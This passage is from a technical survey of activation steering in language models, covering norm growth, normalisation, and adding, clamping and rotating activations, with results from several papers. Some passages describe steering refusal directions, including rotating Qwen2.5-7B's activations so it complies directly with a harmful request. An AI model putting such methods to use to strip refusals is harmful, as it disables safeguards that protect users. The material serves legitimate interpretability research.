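The most detailed map of the area around natural activations comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They hypothesize that the layers funnel activations into regions that lead to coherent text, which they call attracting basins. To find them, they moved each activation x around a circle:

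γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one, and u is a vector of length one at right angles to it. At 0° the point is the activation itself, at 90° it is an equally long vector along u, and at 180° it is the activation's opposite. The researchers passed points on the circle through one or more layers and measured norm growth and speed. Norm growth is the length of the output divided by the length of the input. Speed is how far the output moves for a small change in angle, so where speed is low, the layers bring nearby activations closer together than they do elsewhere on the circle.

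Activation norms generally grow with depth. At most layers, natural activations lay in a norm-growth basin, where norms grew modestly, with much faster growth on either side. Many lay on a small bump at the bottom of the basin, where growth was slightly higher than just beside it. Natural activations also lay in a speed basin, with peaks at around 90° in both directions.

For comparison, the researchers drew Gaussian activations, random vectors with the same mean and covariance as natural ones. These fell inside the norm-growth basin but not on the bump, and their norms shrank at many layers. A layer can shrink an activation only by adding a vector that points partly against it, which is unlikely to happen by chance in thousands of dimensions.

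Norm growth alone was often enough to tell the two kinds apart. Between two natural activations there was also usually a barrier, a stretch of high speed where the layers pull points apart, while pairs of Gaussian activations tended to share one basin. The table gives the AUROC of both signs:

| Model | Norm growth, best layer | Norm growth, worst layer | Barrier between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
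| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.983 | 0.555 | 0.963 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.997 | 0.618 | 0.984 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.965 | 0.478 | 0.938 |

The tests covered 13 to 15 layers in each model, with 128 activations of each kind, and the best layers are those with the most favorable results. The Gaussian activations match natural ones only in mean and covariance, and steered activations may differ from natural ones in other ways. A later section covers whether norm growth could be used to monitor for tampering.

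When the researchers inserted artificial activations partway through Llama, the activations' norm growth gradually approached that of natural ones over the following layers. Random vectors with natural lengths moved into a norm-growth basin almost immediately. Vectors made by shuffling coordinates among natural activations took longer, but one that the researchers tracked ended up on the bump. This is good evidence that the layers make strange activations behave more like natural ones, but it doesn't show that they recover the information that was there before.

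### Steering as a move between basins

Finlayson and colleagues think steering works by moving activations from one basin to another. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, they found two basins along the direction that separates refusals from compliant answers. When they moved only the activations of the response's first token into the refusal basin, the model refused to answer "Why is the sky blue?", and the activations of later tokens fell in that basin without further steering.

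They found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek in Llama 3.1 8B, and the English one was the largest. This could help explain why English was the easiest target in Srivastav's experiments, though most of those used other models.

If steering moves activations between basins, a fixed strength will undershoot for some tokens and overshoot for others. The researchers therefore chose a strength for each token that placed its activation at the lowest-speed point of the next basin. They compared this with the plain English-to-Chinese vector, with one fixed strength tuned on 1,000 Wikipedia tokens, and with the best strength for each token, found by testing different strengths. The table shows the share of most likely next tokens in each group, for 10,000 tokens from each source. The rest were neutral tokens, such as punctuation.

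| Strength | Non-Chinese, Wikipedia | Non-Chinese, web | Chinese, Wikipedia | Chinese, web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.16% | 18.74% | 59.23% | 58.61% |
| Tuned | 11.18% | 8.18% | 68.07% | 74.81% |
| Adaptive | 10.55% | 6.61% | 69.10% | 77.94% |
| Best possible | 4.43% | 3.92% | 79.13% | 82.36% |

Compared with the tuned strength, the adaptive strength cut non-Chinese tokens by 19% on web text but only 6% on Wikipedia. The gains are consistent and support the idea that the basins affect the output. But the test covered only single next tokens, not whole passages, so it can't show whether adaptive steering prevents incoherent text.

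The method has other limits. To isolate the effect of the MLPs, the researchers removed all earlier text except the start-of-sequence token in many of the probes. Norm growth looked similar with the full text in place, but any correction through attention would be missing from the other probes. The circles also keep the norm fixed, but adding a steering vector usually changes it.

### Direction matters as well as distance

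Two changes to an activation can be the same length but degrade the model's output by very different amounts. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction shifts it by the SAE's error. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed an earlier finding that this shift changes GPT-2's next-token probabilities far more than adding a random vector of the same length. The earlier finding had made SAE errors seem strangely harmful.

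Lee and Heimersheim showed that the random vectors were unusually harmless. A uniformly random vector spreads its length over all dimensions, including many in which natural activations hardly vary. Random vectors with the same covariance as natural activations caused damage much closer to that of the SAE errors, and nearly the same at layer 6. SAE errors aren't random noise, since a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the activation, according to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

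They also found that what a push removes can matter more than what it adds. Moving from activation A toward activation B adds some of B but also subtracts some of A, and this changed the output more than equally long pushes that left A in place. Heimersheim and Mendel had reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to pushes toward natural activations than to pushes in random directions. The new result led them to add a note that they were now less confident in that finding.

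Most of a random push might have no effect on the output, but the estimates of inert dimensions in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) are unreliable. The paper reports that 94% of the dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B and 86% in Qwen2.5-3B are inert. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the directions in which activations varied noticeably over 200 prompts and assumed that the rest have no effect on the output. With one activation per prompt, 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions, so at least 95% of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look inert whether or not they affect the output. The percentages also don't follow from the paper's formula, since the 57 active directions it reports for Llama would leave 98.6% inert.

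In their logit measurements, however, adding a second vector of the same length at right angles to a steering vector moved the logits 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector had. In a separate test, adding vectors at right angles hardly changed how formal, polite or positive the text was. Adding a vector can therefore leave the measured trait almost unchanged while altering much else.

### When a push exceeds the correction

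A steering vector at right angles to the activation turns it by about 20° at a relative strength of 0.37, 45° at a strength of 1, and 84° at a strength of 10. No strength can turn it past 90°. Speed peaked at roughly 90° in Finlayson and colleagues' random circles, so very strong steering can leave the activation where the layers amplify small differences instead of reducing them. Along a meaningful direction, such as refusal or language, the activation may enter another basin on the way, and the text can then stay coherent with different content.

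Some correction continues even outside the basins. When Finlayson and colleagues inserted random vectors with natural lengths into Llama, the norms grew very fast at first, then slowly, and finally approached natural growth. But the layers have no information about which text the activation came from, so they may move it to a region that is natural for some other text.

The correction also takes several layers, and until it is complete, each layer adds distorted keys and values to the KV cache. Steering several layers or every token adds another push before the model has corrected the last one. This may be why steering a whole prompt lowered the usable strength so much in the experiments with Gemma and Llama described earlier, though the interpolation studies did not test this explanation.

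In GPT-2, Lee and Heimersheim found that the average change in next-token probabilities was small at first, then rose roughly linearly as the perturbation grew. The individual interpolation curves suggest that this average may hide sudden jumps that happen at different perturbation strengths for different tokens.

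## Activation norms, normalisation and the limit of strong steering

How much a steering vector changes an activation's direction depends on the activation's norm. Norms vary a lot within one model because every layer adds to the residual stream, usually increasing its norm.

### Why norms grow with depth

Let r be the residual stream before a layer and f the vector that the layer adds. The squared norm afterwards is:

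‖r + f‖² = ‖r‖² + 2(r·f) + ‖f‖²

The middle term is positive if f points partly along r, negative if it points partly against r, and zero if the two are at right angles. Unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. The norm therefore tends to grow unless the layers consistently cancel what is already in the stream, as Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*.

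Addition alone makes the norm grow slowly. In *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*, Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) consider L layers that each add an independent vector of length 1. The expected squared norm is then L, so the norm is about √L, and going from 25 layers to 100 only doubles it. Growth is multiplicative if the updates lengthen along with the stream. Suppose f always has c times the length of r, and the cosine of the angle between them is always ρ. Then:

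‖r + f‖ = ‖r‖ · √(1 + 2ρc + c²)

Each layer now multiplies the norm by the same factor, which is exponential growth.

Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, found that the norm of GPT-2 XL's residual stream grows by about 4.5% per layer from layer 5 to layer 41, or roughly fivefold. To produce this growth, each layer's update would need a norm of about 30% of the stream's if it were at right angles to the stream, but only 4.5% if it pointed along it. The actual updates were too small to produce the growth at right angles, so they must point partly along the stream.

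Each layer reads an activation rescaled to a standard size, so a longer residual stream can't by itself make the updates longer. Heimersheim and Turner considered two other causes: later layers might have larger weights, or later activations might contain more features, which can lengthen a layer's output even when its input has the same norm. To tell these apart, they fed random vectors of a standard size into each MLP. From layer 30 to layer 43, the outputs grew at the same rate as outputs from real activations, which suggests that much of the growth comes from the weights, though they did not fully work out how. Their favored explanation is that layers write new information slightly larger than the old because deleting the old is harder. To delete it, a layer would have to subtract exactly the right amount, but normalisation removes the norm from the layer's input.

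The random vectors also produced MLP outputs with much larger norms than real activations did, and switched on about four times as many neurons. So an activation with an ordinary norm can still cause an abnormal response.

The curve differs between models. Heimersheim and Turner found that norms grew faster than exponentially in the smallest GPT-2 models and shrank in some models from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. The first token was an exception, which a later section covers. In Llama 3.1 70B, according to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), the layers' updates become much smaller relative to the residual stream around the middle of the network, and only the last few layers make large changes again.

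### What normalisation does to a push

A layer's computation depends far more on an activation's direction than on its length, as *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) notes. Suppose a steering vector is at right angles to the activation h and has relative strength g. Write ĥ and v̂ for the two vectors scaled to length one. Leaving aside the learned constants, RMSNorm then gives:

√d · (ĥ + g·v̂) / √(1 + g²)

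Here d is the number of coordinates. The share of the steering vector, g/√(1 + g²), approaches 1 but never exceeds it. The share of the original activation, 1/√(1 + g²), shrinks toward zero. For an activation of norm 100, the numbers are:

| Length added | Angle turned | New norm | Share of original | Share of steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6° | 100.5 | 0.995 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 45° | 141 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
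| 1,000 | 84° | 1,005 | 0.100 | 0.995 |

The two shares are the perpendicular sides of a right triangle, so their squares add up to one. In the last row, the residual stream still holds the whole original activation, but the next layer receives it at a tenth of its usual size. Adding a large vector therefore hides information about the text almost as effectively as deleting that information. In experiments that steered single neurons, *Leverage Is Not Reach* (2026) found that the measured share of the steering vector matched the formula to two decimal places in six model architectures.

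The extra length also weakens later corrections. An update of length 20 at right angles to the stream turns an activation of norm 100 by 11°, but one of norm 1,005 by only 1°. A layer can't compensate by writing a longer update for that token, because normalisation has removed the token's norm from its input. Figliolia and Millidge describe this problem in ordinary models, where a layer can match the norm only on average and has too little effect on tokens with unusually long activations. Strong steering creates such tokens, which may be one reason why the error correction described in the previous section fails under a large push, though the MLPs may also produce longer outputs in response to an unfamiliar direction, as they did with the random vectors.

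### Relative strength as a unit

Adding a perpendicular vector of length 100 turns an activation of norm 100 by 45° and one of norm 500 by 11°. Activation norms grow fivefold inside GPT-2 XL, so the same vector can be a drastic change in an early layer and a mild one in a late layer. Steering vectors built from each layer's own activations also tend to lengthen with depth, which partly offsets this, but you can't tell by how much from the multiplier alone.

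*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids the problem by defining the strength as a fraction of each token's norm:

h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂

The strength α then has the same meaning in every layer and model, and the paper varies it from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This unit works only for additive methods. Rotation, for example, uses an angle instead. A later section covers experiments that vary angle and norm separately.

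Coherence can fall well before the steering vector is as long as the activation. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct between calm and stormy prose for an art installation based on Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. They generated 4,480 passages, trying eight steering strengths in each of the 28 layers, from 0.05 to 0.5 times the layer's average activation norm. Even at 0.5, a vector at right angles to the activation turns it by only 27°. A judge model rated coherence from 1 to 5, giving Conrad's own passages an average of 4.91. Ratings fell as strength rose, including in the middle layers, where strong steering controlled the prose best. For the installation, the researchers chose eight combinations of layer and strength with an average rating of 3.5.

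*Leverage Is Not Reach* gives better evidence that damage depends on the size of the steering vector relative to the activations. It divides the steering dose at which a model collapsed by a budget based on the norm of the residual stream. The resulting coefficient stayed on the order of one within each model, although norms varied about tenfold across layers. But it differed between models, averaging about 1.5 in the Qwen and Llama families and 0.31 in Gemma.

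Gemma may be more fragile by this measure because a single direction dominates its residual stream. Suppose an activation has norm 100, with a component of 99 along a direction that all tokens share. The remainder, which distinguishes this token from others, has a norm of only about 14, so a push of 31 at right angles to the shared direction is more than twice as long. The paper reports a weak link between the coefficient and how widely activations spread over directions, and this link depends mostly on Gemma.

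Depth seems to matter even when the steering is equally strong relative to the activation. In a 2-billion-parameter model, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the range of steering coefficients it tested made the output incoherent at layer 24 but not at layer 22. It attributes this to the activation norms, about 188 at layer 24 and 75 at layer 22, which made the push at layer 24 about 2.5 times as strong. But if the push was the coefficient times the norm, as the paper's description implies, it was the same size relative to the activation at both layers. The norms alone would then not explain the collapse, and the later layer would be more fragile, as in Srivastav's experiments.

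No single relative strength is therefore safe for every model, layer and direction.

### The rise and fall of token probabilities

The simplified model that Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse has no normalisation or later layers, which makes it possible to calculate exactly how steering changes the output. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after prompts that show the target concept, minus its average log-probability after the contrasting prompts. If p(z) is the token's probability without steering, then its probability at strength α is:

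p_α(z) = p(z)·e^(αM(z)) / Σ p(z′)·e^(αM(z′))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Differentiating gives the rate at which the probability changes:

dp_α(z)/dα = p_α(z) · (M(z) − average M)

A token becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average M, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. Stronger steering shifts probability toward tokens with high M, which raises the average. Tokens with the highest M therefore keep becoming more likely, while those with the lowest M become less likely throughout. Every other token's probability peaks when the average reaches its M.

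In the earlier example, each unit of steering added 3, 2 and 0 to the logits of "joy", "happy" and "table", so these numbers act as M. The average starts at 0.28 and reaches 2 at a strength of about 1.56. At that strength, the probability of "happy" peaks at 51%, and it then falls as "joy" gains probability. The combined probability of the target words keeps rising with strength, along a roughly S-shaped curve, even when the probability of one of them falls.

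The same formula shows how fast prediction gets worse. For small α, the increase in cross-entropy is approximately:

ΔCE ≈ ½ · α² · (variance of M, averaged over prompts)

Doubling a small steering strength therefore quadruples the damage. A vector that affects all likely tokens equally would do no harm, because M would have no variance. The formula has no term proportional to α because Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that the unsteered model predicts its training data perfectly, so the loss is lowest at α = 0.

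They conclude that steering always harms overall performance. This is true in their model, but a real language model is imperfect and could in principle improve slightly under a well-chosen vector. The result also concerns an average over all text, so it doesn't conflict with the weddings vector that helped GPT-2 XL predict sentences about weddings.

The other assumptions are stronger. Each concept has its own set of tokens, each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, and the probability of the next token depends only on whether that token belongs to the prompt's concept. They fit the nine-letter alphabet better than they fit English.

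### The large-strength limit in a transformer

A separate result, Proposition 4.1, applies to transformers with attention, MLPs and normalisation, and requires none of these assumptions about concepts. As the strength α grows without limit, the logits approach:

W · Norm(v)

Here Norm is the model's final normalisation step and W is the matrix that turns the last activation into logits. For negative strengths, −v takes the place of v. The prompt has dropped out of the formula entirely. The proof takes three steps:

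1. Steering changes the activation to h + αv. The later layers add their outputs to it, so the last activation is h + αv + R(α), where R(α) is the sum of those outputs.
2. Each later layer normalises its input first. However large α is, the attention and MLP blocks receive vectors of limited size and produce outputs of limited size. R(α) therefore stays below a fixed bound.
3. The term αv has no bound. Once it is much longer than h and R(α) together, the last activation points almost exactly along v. The final normalisation removes the length, leaving Norm(v).

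The proof requires normalisation before each block and a non-zero steering vector at every token. With LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean, the vector's coordinates also can't all be equal. Otherwise the vector can be anything, including random. Later layers with bounded outputs couldn't prevent the result even if they worked perfectly.

How soon a model approaches the limit depends on how much the later layers add to the residual stream. Steering in an early layer has to outweigh the updates of nearly the whole network, but just before the last layer it has to outweigh only one layer's update. At equal relative strength, late steering should therefore approach the limit sooner, which may contribute to the fragility of late layers.

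The theorems about the simplified model and the result for transformers disagree about the far end of the curve:

| Quantity | Simplified model | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one token | Proved: most tokens rise to a peak, then fall | Observed in tests |
| Combined probability of the target concept | Proved: S-shaped rise | Mostly observed, with some dips |
| Cross-entropy near zero strength | Proved: grows with α² | Observed in tests |
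| Probabilities at very large strength | Only tokens with the highest M remain | Proved: a fixed distribution that depends on v |
| Cross-entropy at very large strength | Keeps rising | Levels off |

The difference comes from normalisation. Without it, the gaps between logits keep widening as the steering strength α increases, and the cross-entropy eventually grows in proportion to α. In a transformer, the final normalisation limits the logits, so several tokens can keep substantial probabilities however strong the steering is.

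### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on models ranging from a one-layer GPT with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B, including GPT-2, Gemma 3, Llama 2 and Mistral models. They steered toward 12 concepts and found the predicted peaks in every model family. The evidence consists mainly of curves for the eight tokens most likely at the highest steering strength, so it doesn't establish what share of the vocabulary behaves this way.

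At a multiplier of 200, the ten most likely tokens included "horrifying" and "murderous" for evil, "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for math, and "cardiovascular" and "clinical" for medicine. When the researchers scaled the steering vectors to length one, they used a multiplier of 2,000 to identify the dominant tokens. This is another sign that a raw multiplier means little without the vector's length.

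Steering in early layers more often favored tokens unrelated to the concept. This may be because the output matrix, which the limit formula applies directly to the steering vector, is trained on the last layer's activations. An early-layer vector may represent the same concept in a form that the matrix doesn't turn into the right words. The simplified model also identified the dominant tokens less well when the researchers steered intermediate layers. These tokens generally had the most extreme values of M when the final layer was steered, but not when intermediate layers were.

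The researchers generated 32 continuations of each of 12 prompts at every steering strength, and a judge model labelled whether each continuation expressed the concept. The share that did mostly followed an S-shaped curve as strength increased. In some cases it dipped because a hyphen or full stop had become the most likely token and the output degenerated into punctuation. For evil in Gemma 3 1B, the curve had an early bump because the judge labelled words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judge prompt removed most of the bump. Even a clean curve does not show that the text was good, because the original prompt told the judge to accept any word linked to the concept, whether or not the sentence made sense.

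Cross-entropy rose in a U shape around zero and levelled off at large positive and negative steering strengths, as predicted. On the plateau, the model uses nearly the same probabilities for every prompt. A fixed set of probabilities does best when it matches how often each token occurs in text overall, so the plateau can't be lower than the loss from predicting by token frequency alone. It can be much higher, since a distribution full of words about joy, for example, predicts most text badly. Two strengths on the plateau give almost the same cross-entropy, even if one is ten times the other.

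The limit explains the damage at high steering strengths better than it explains where the damage begins. Wei and colleagues saw coherence fall at relative strengths of 0.5 or less. At 0.5, with a steering vector at right angles to the original activation, the original activation still has a share of 0.89 in the next layer's input. The layers can still use information from the prompt, so mistakes at these strengths must have other causes, such as a wrong topic, disturbed attention or abnormal MLP outputs.

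### Why fixed probabilities cause repetition

In ordinary text, each new token changes what is likely to come next. After writing "happiness", a model normally gives very little probability to another "happiness". But if steering continues at every token, then in the large-strength limit the model uses the same probabilities at each step, whatever it has already written.

Always picking the most likely token then produces the endless single word mentioned at the start, while random sampling produces a jumble of the likely tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the chance that the next token repeats the current one is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. The text becomes more repetitive as the probabilities favor fewer tokens, and closer to token salad as they spread out.

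The same reasoning applies to stopping. If the end-of-text token has a fixed probability of 5%, the output will last 20 tokens on average, whether or not a sentence is complete. If the probability is close to zero, the model will continue until the program cuts it off. A fixed stopping probability could explain some truncated outputs, but a model that still responds to its context might also produce them by wrongly predicting the end.

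Loops of whole sentences need a different explanation. One degenerate passage from the *Typhoon* project repeats "Soft breeze blows across the deck of the launch." Sampling from a fixed distribution would almost never produce those words in the same order twice. The model has to use the preceding words to choose the next one when it repeats a sentence, so it can't have reached the limit. A later section examines how such loops depend on feedback from the text already written.

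## Adding, clamping and rotating activations

Most of the results so far come from adding a vector. This shifts every token's activation by the same amount, whatever the activation already contains, and a large enough shift overwhelms the prompt's influence. Other operations take the current activation into account. They set its component along a direction to a chosen value, remove that component, or rotate the activation toward the direction without making it longer.

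### What each operation changes

Let v̂ be the steering direction scaled to length one. Any activation h splits into two parts:

h = ρv̂ + w

Here ρ is the scalar projection of h onto v̂, and w is the rest of h, which is perpendicular to v̂. The vector ŵ is w scaled to length one.

| Operation | New activation | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Adding | h + αv̂ | w, and the gaps between tokens' projections |
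| Removing the direction | h − ρv̂ | w |
| Clamping the projection to c | h + (c − ρ)v̂ | w |
| Rotating to a set angle | ‖h‖ · (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) · ŵ) | The norm, and the direction of w |

In the last row, γ is the cosine of the angle between the new activation and v̂. Removing a direction is the same as clamping the activation's projection onto it to zero.

Now take two tokens whose activations have norm 20 and whose projections are 2 and 8:

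| Operation | Projections | Lengths of w | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 8 | 19.9 and 18.3 | 20 and 20 |
| Adding 10 | 12 and 18 | 19.9 and 18.3 | 23.2 and 25.7 |
| Removing | 0 and 0 | 19.9 and 18.3 | 19.9 and 18.3 |
| Clamping to 10 | 10 and 10 | 19.9 and 18.3 | 22.3 and 20.9 |
| Rotating to γ = 0.5 | 10 and 10 | 17.3 and 17.3 | 20 and 20 |

Suppose natural projections onto a concept's direction range from 0 to 12, and two tokens have projections of 2 and 8. Adding 10 moves the second token to 18, well outside that range, because its projection was already high. Clamping to 10 keeps both tokens within the range, but it raises the first by 8 and the second by only 2. If the first token is a comma or a word about something else, 2 may have been the right value, and clamping has changed that token the most. Clamping would also lower a token at 12 to 10, which weakens the concept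 where it was strongest.

Rotating to a set angle has the same problem as clamping. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a single target angle forces a large rotation on tokens whose activations are nearly perpendicular to the direction, so they scale each token's target by how far its activation already points along the direction. To keep the norm constant, rotation also shrinks w, by 13% for the first token here, which loses some of the information about the text.

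### Repeating an edit at several layers

Additions accumulate because the residual stream carries each one forward. If the layers in between don't change the projections, adding 10 at three layers raises projections of 2 and 8 to 32 and 38, while clamping to 10 at three layers sets both to 10.

The layers may also partly reverse the edits. Suppose they subtract 3 from the projection after each of the first two edits. The first token's projection, which starts at 2, then goes to 12, 9, 19, 16 and 26 with addition, and to 10, 7, 10, 7 and 10 with clamping. Repeated clamping therefore cancels any correction the layers make along that direction without pushing the projection past the target. It also cancels legitimate changes, such as a layer's update when the text changes topic.

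Rotating an activation to a set angle works like clamping, whereas repeated rotations by a set angle add up until the activation points along the direction. Angles have an advantage over clamped values when an edit spans many layers, because an angle of 60° means the same at every layer, while a projection of 10 is usually a smaller part of a late activation than of an early one.

### Clamping a feature of a sparse autoencoder

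Clamping an SAE feature replaces its amount fᵢ with c. The decoder can then rebuild the activation from the altered list. With SAE(h) for the rebuilt activation before the change and dᵢ for the feature's direction, the result is:

SAE(h) + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

This drops the SAE's reconstruction error, h − SAE(h), which was up to about a third of the variance in Templeton and colleagues' SAEs. The model would lose that part even if c equalled fᵢ and the feature didn't change at all. A survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), warns that steering through an SAE in this way costs more capability because of the reconstruction error. Adding the error back avoids the loss:

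h + (c − fᵢ)dᵢ

On tokens where the feature is inactive, fᵢ is zero, so clamping the feature to c is the same as adding c times dᵢ. A rare feature, such as one for a famous bridge, is inactive on most tokens. Clamping the feature also differs from clamping the projection on dᵢ, because the encoder computes fᵢ with its own weights and fᵢ, unlike a projection, can't be negative.

Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce Golden Gate Claude with an open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and an Eiffel Tower feature in layer 15. The highest recorded value of this feature was 4.77. Anthropic had used five to ten times the maximum, and Claude stayed coherent. The equivalent range for Llama would be about 25 to 50, but values above 20 almost always produced gibberish.

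Louapre found it unclear why Claude could tolerate so much more steering. One possible reason is that the same multiple of a feature's maximum can be a stronger push in one model than in another, relative to the model's activations. Typical activations in layer 15 of Llama had a norm of about 15, so ten times the maximum would be a push about three times as long as the activation. If the bridge feature's maximum was smaller relative to Claude's activations, the same multiple was a gentler push. Claude 3 Sonnet may also be more robust.

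The workable range in Llama was narrow and varied by prompt. The model answered "Who are you?" by describing itself as a large metal structure at a strength of 8, and with repetitive gibberish at 11. Its response to a request for business ideas showed no obvious effect at 8 and mentioned the Eiffel Tower at 11. Louapre then tested a range of strengths on 50 prompts, and a judge model scored the responses from 0 to 2 each on presence of the concept, instruction-following and fluency. The best strength was about half the norm of a typical activation. Beyond the workable range, the output turned into strings such as "E E E E E", which no longer expressed the concept either.

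On 400 further prompts at the best strength, the steered model averaged 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction-following and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three scores averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model whose system prompt included an instruction to mention the tower. An answer's harmonic mean is zero if any of its scores is zero, so the gap between 0.44 and the separate averages suggests that many answers scored zero on at least one measure, for example by being fluent but never mentioning the tower.

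All of these results come from addition. When Louapre switched to clamping at the same strength, the concept score rose and the other scores did not get worse. AxBench, an earlier comparison of steering methods, however, found that clamping worked less well than adding in Gemma models. Louapre suggests that the difference may come from the model or the concept. He also suggests that clamping overrides "suppressor" features that counteract the steering. This would require the value to be below zero before clamping, since otherwise clamping it to c raises it no more than adding c does. A projection can be negative but an SAE feature's activation can't, so clamping may well work differently for the two.

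Louapre also tried steering two features, in layers 15 and 19, and then eight features across layers 11 to 23. Both versions worked only marginally better than steering a single feature. The features may have been redundant, or the noise in the scores may have kept the search from finding good steering strengths.

Clamping can also damage unrelated abilities. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), clamping refusal features to high values in Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse more unsafe prompts but lowered its benchmark scores. A feature may mean something different at ordinary values than at extreme ones. *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that, by Anthropic's own automated ratings, the median text on which the Golden Gate feature is active is unrelated to the bridge. The model's behavior when a feature is clamped to ten times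 its maximum activation is therefore weak evidence about what the feature does in normal use.

### The case for rotation

Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, argue that steering should change an activation's direction but not its length. Their reasons include the growth of norms with depth and the effect of normalisation, both covered in the previous section. They also point out that adding a vector can't turn an activation to the opposite side of the steering direction and beyond, while a rotation can turn it through a full circle.

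Their method works in a fixed plane with axes b₁ and b₂, at right angles to each other. The first axis is the feature direction, such as refusal. Let P be the part of h that lies in the plane. For a chosen angle θ, the new activation is:

h − P + ‖P‖ · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The rotation leaves everything outside the plane unchanged, which should limit side effects on other features. Vu and Nguyen steered models with 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B refused a harmful request at 20°, complied indirectly at 100° and directly at 200°, and redirected the user to something harmless at 300°. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already align with the target feature.

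Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Selective Steering*, found that this method often broke down, especially in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They measured perplexity every 10 degrees around the circle in eight models and treated values above 2 as a sign of instability. Both of Vu and Nguyen's versions often exceeded 2, while selective steering never did. Dang and Ngo attribute the failures partly to the formula above, which they say does not preserve the norm.

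The original formula preserves the activation's norm, because it leaves the part outside the plane unchanged and keeps the length ‖P‖ of the part inside. But it removes the differences in direction between tokens within the plane. At θ = 0°, for example, it moves a token with in-plane coordinates (3, 4) to (5, 0), and every other token also ends up pointing along b₁. Selective steering instead turns each token by θ from its current direction, so at 0° the token stays at (3, 4). The original formula therefore resembles clamping, while selective steering resembles adding.

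Selective steering also edits fewer layers, rotating activations only where the averages for harmful and harmless prompts have projections of opposite sign on the feature direction. The improvement could come from the smaller number of edited layers, the change of formula, or both, but it can't come from preserving the norm, since both formulas do that.

### Separating angle from norm

The best evidence on whether keeping the norm constant protects the model comes from *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026). The paper compares six steering operations in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. All six use the same difference-of-means direction, built from 256 pairs of completions, and edit the activation of every token at a layer three quarters of the way through the network. The concepts are truthfulness,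 toxicity and sentiment, with two datasets for sentiment.

They define an activation's concept score as its cosine similarity with the direction. In the table, γ is the target score and β is a multiplier on the norm.

| Operation | New activation | Keeps the norm | Same score for all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αv̂ | No | No |
| Rescaled addition | h + αv̂, scaled back to length ‖h‖ | Yes | No |
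| Matched addition | h + αv̂, with α chosen per token | No | Yes |
| Spherical steering | ‖h‖ · (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) · ŵ) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed-angle rotation | h turned toward v̂ by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Scaled spherical steering | β‖h‖ · (γv̂ + √(1 − γ²) · ŵ) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

For matched addition, a token whose score is already γ₀ needs:

α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − γ₀²) / √(1 − γ²) − γ₀)

This gives the same direction as spherical steering but a different length. An activation that starts at right angles to v̂ becomes 15% longer at γ = 0.5 and 40% longer at γ = 0.7.

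Before steering, the researchers tested which part of an activation carries concept information by training linear classifiers to recognize each concept from the whole activation, its direction alone, or its norm alone. In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, accuracy with the direction alone was within one percentage point of accuracy with the whole activation. For example, on sentiment in short film reviews, classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reached 92.5% with the whole activation, 92.4% with the direction and 53.4% with the norm. Classifiers using only the norm never did much better than guessing, even in Gemma, where norms vary far more between prompts than in the other model families. These results support the idea behind rotation, at least for these concepts.

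It doesn't follow that the norm should stay constant. At high target scores, spherical steering raised perplexity much more than matched addition and lowered MMLU accuracy more, although both produced the same directions. To isolate the effect, the researchers held the direction fixed and changed only β. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of the unsteered model's:

| Target score γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
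|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, increasing the activation norm by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8, and the largest norm gave the best results in all 70 test splits. Performance on the target tasks varied by at most 2.5 percentage points across the four norms.

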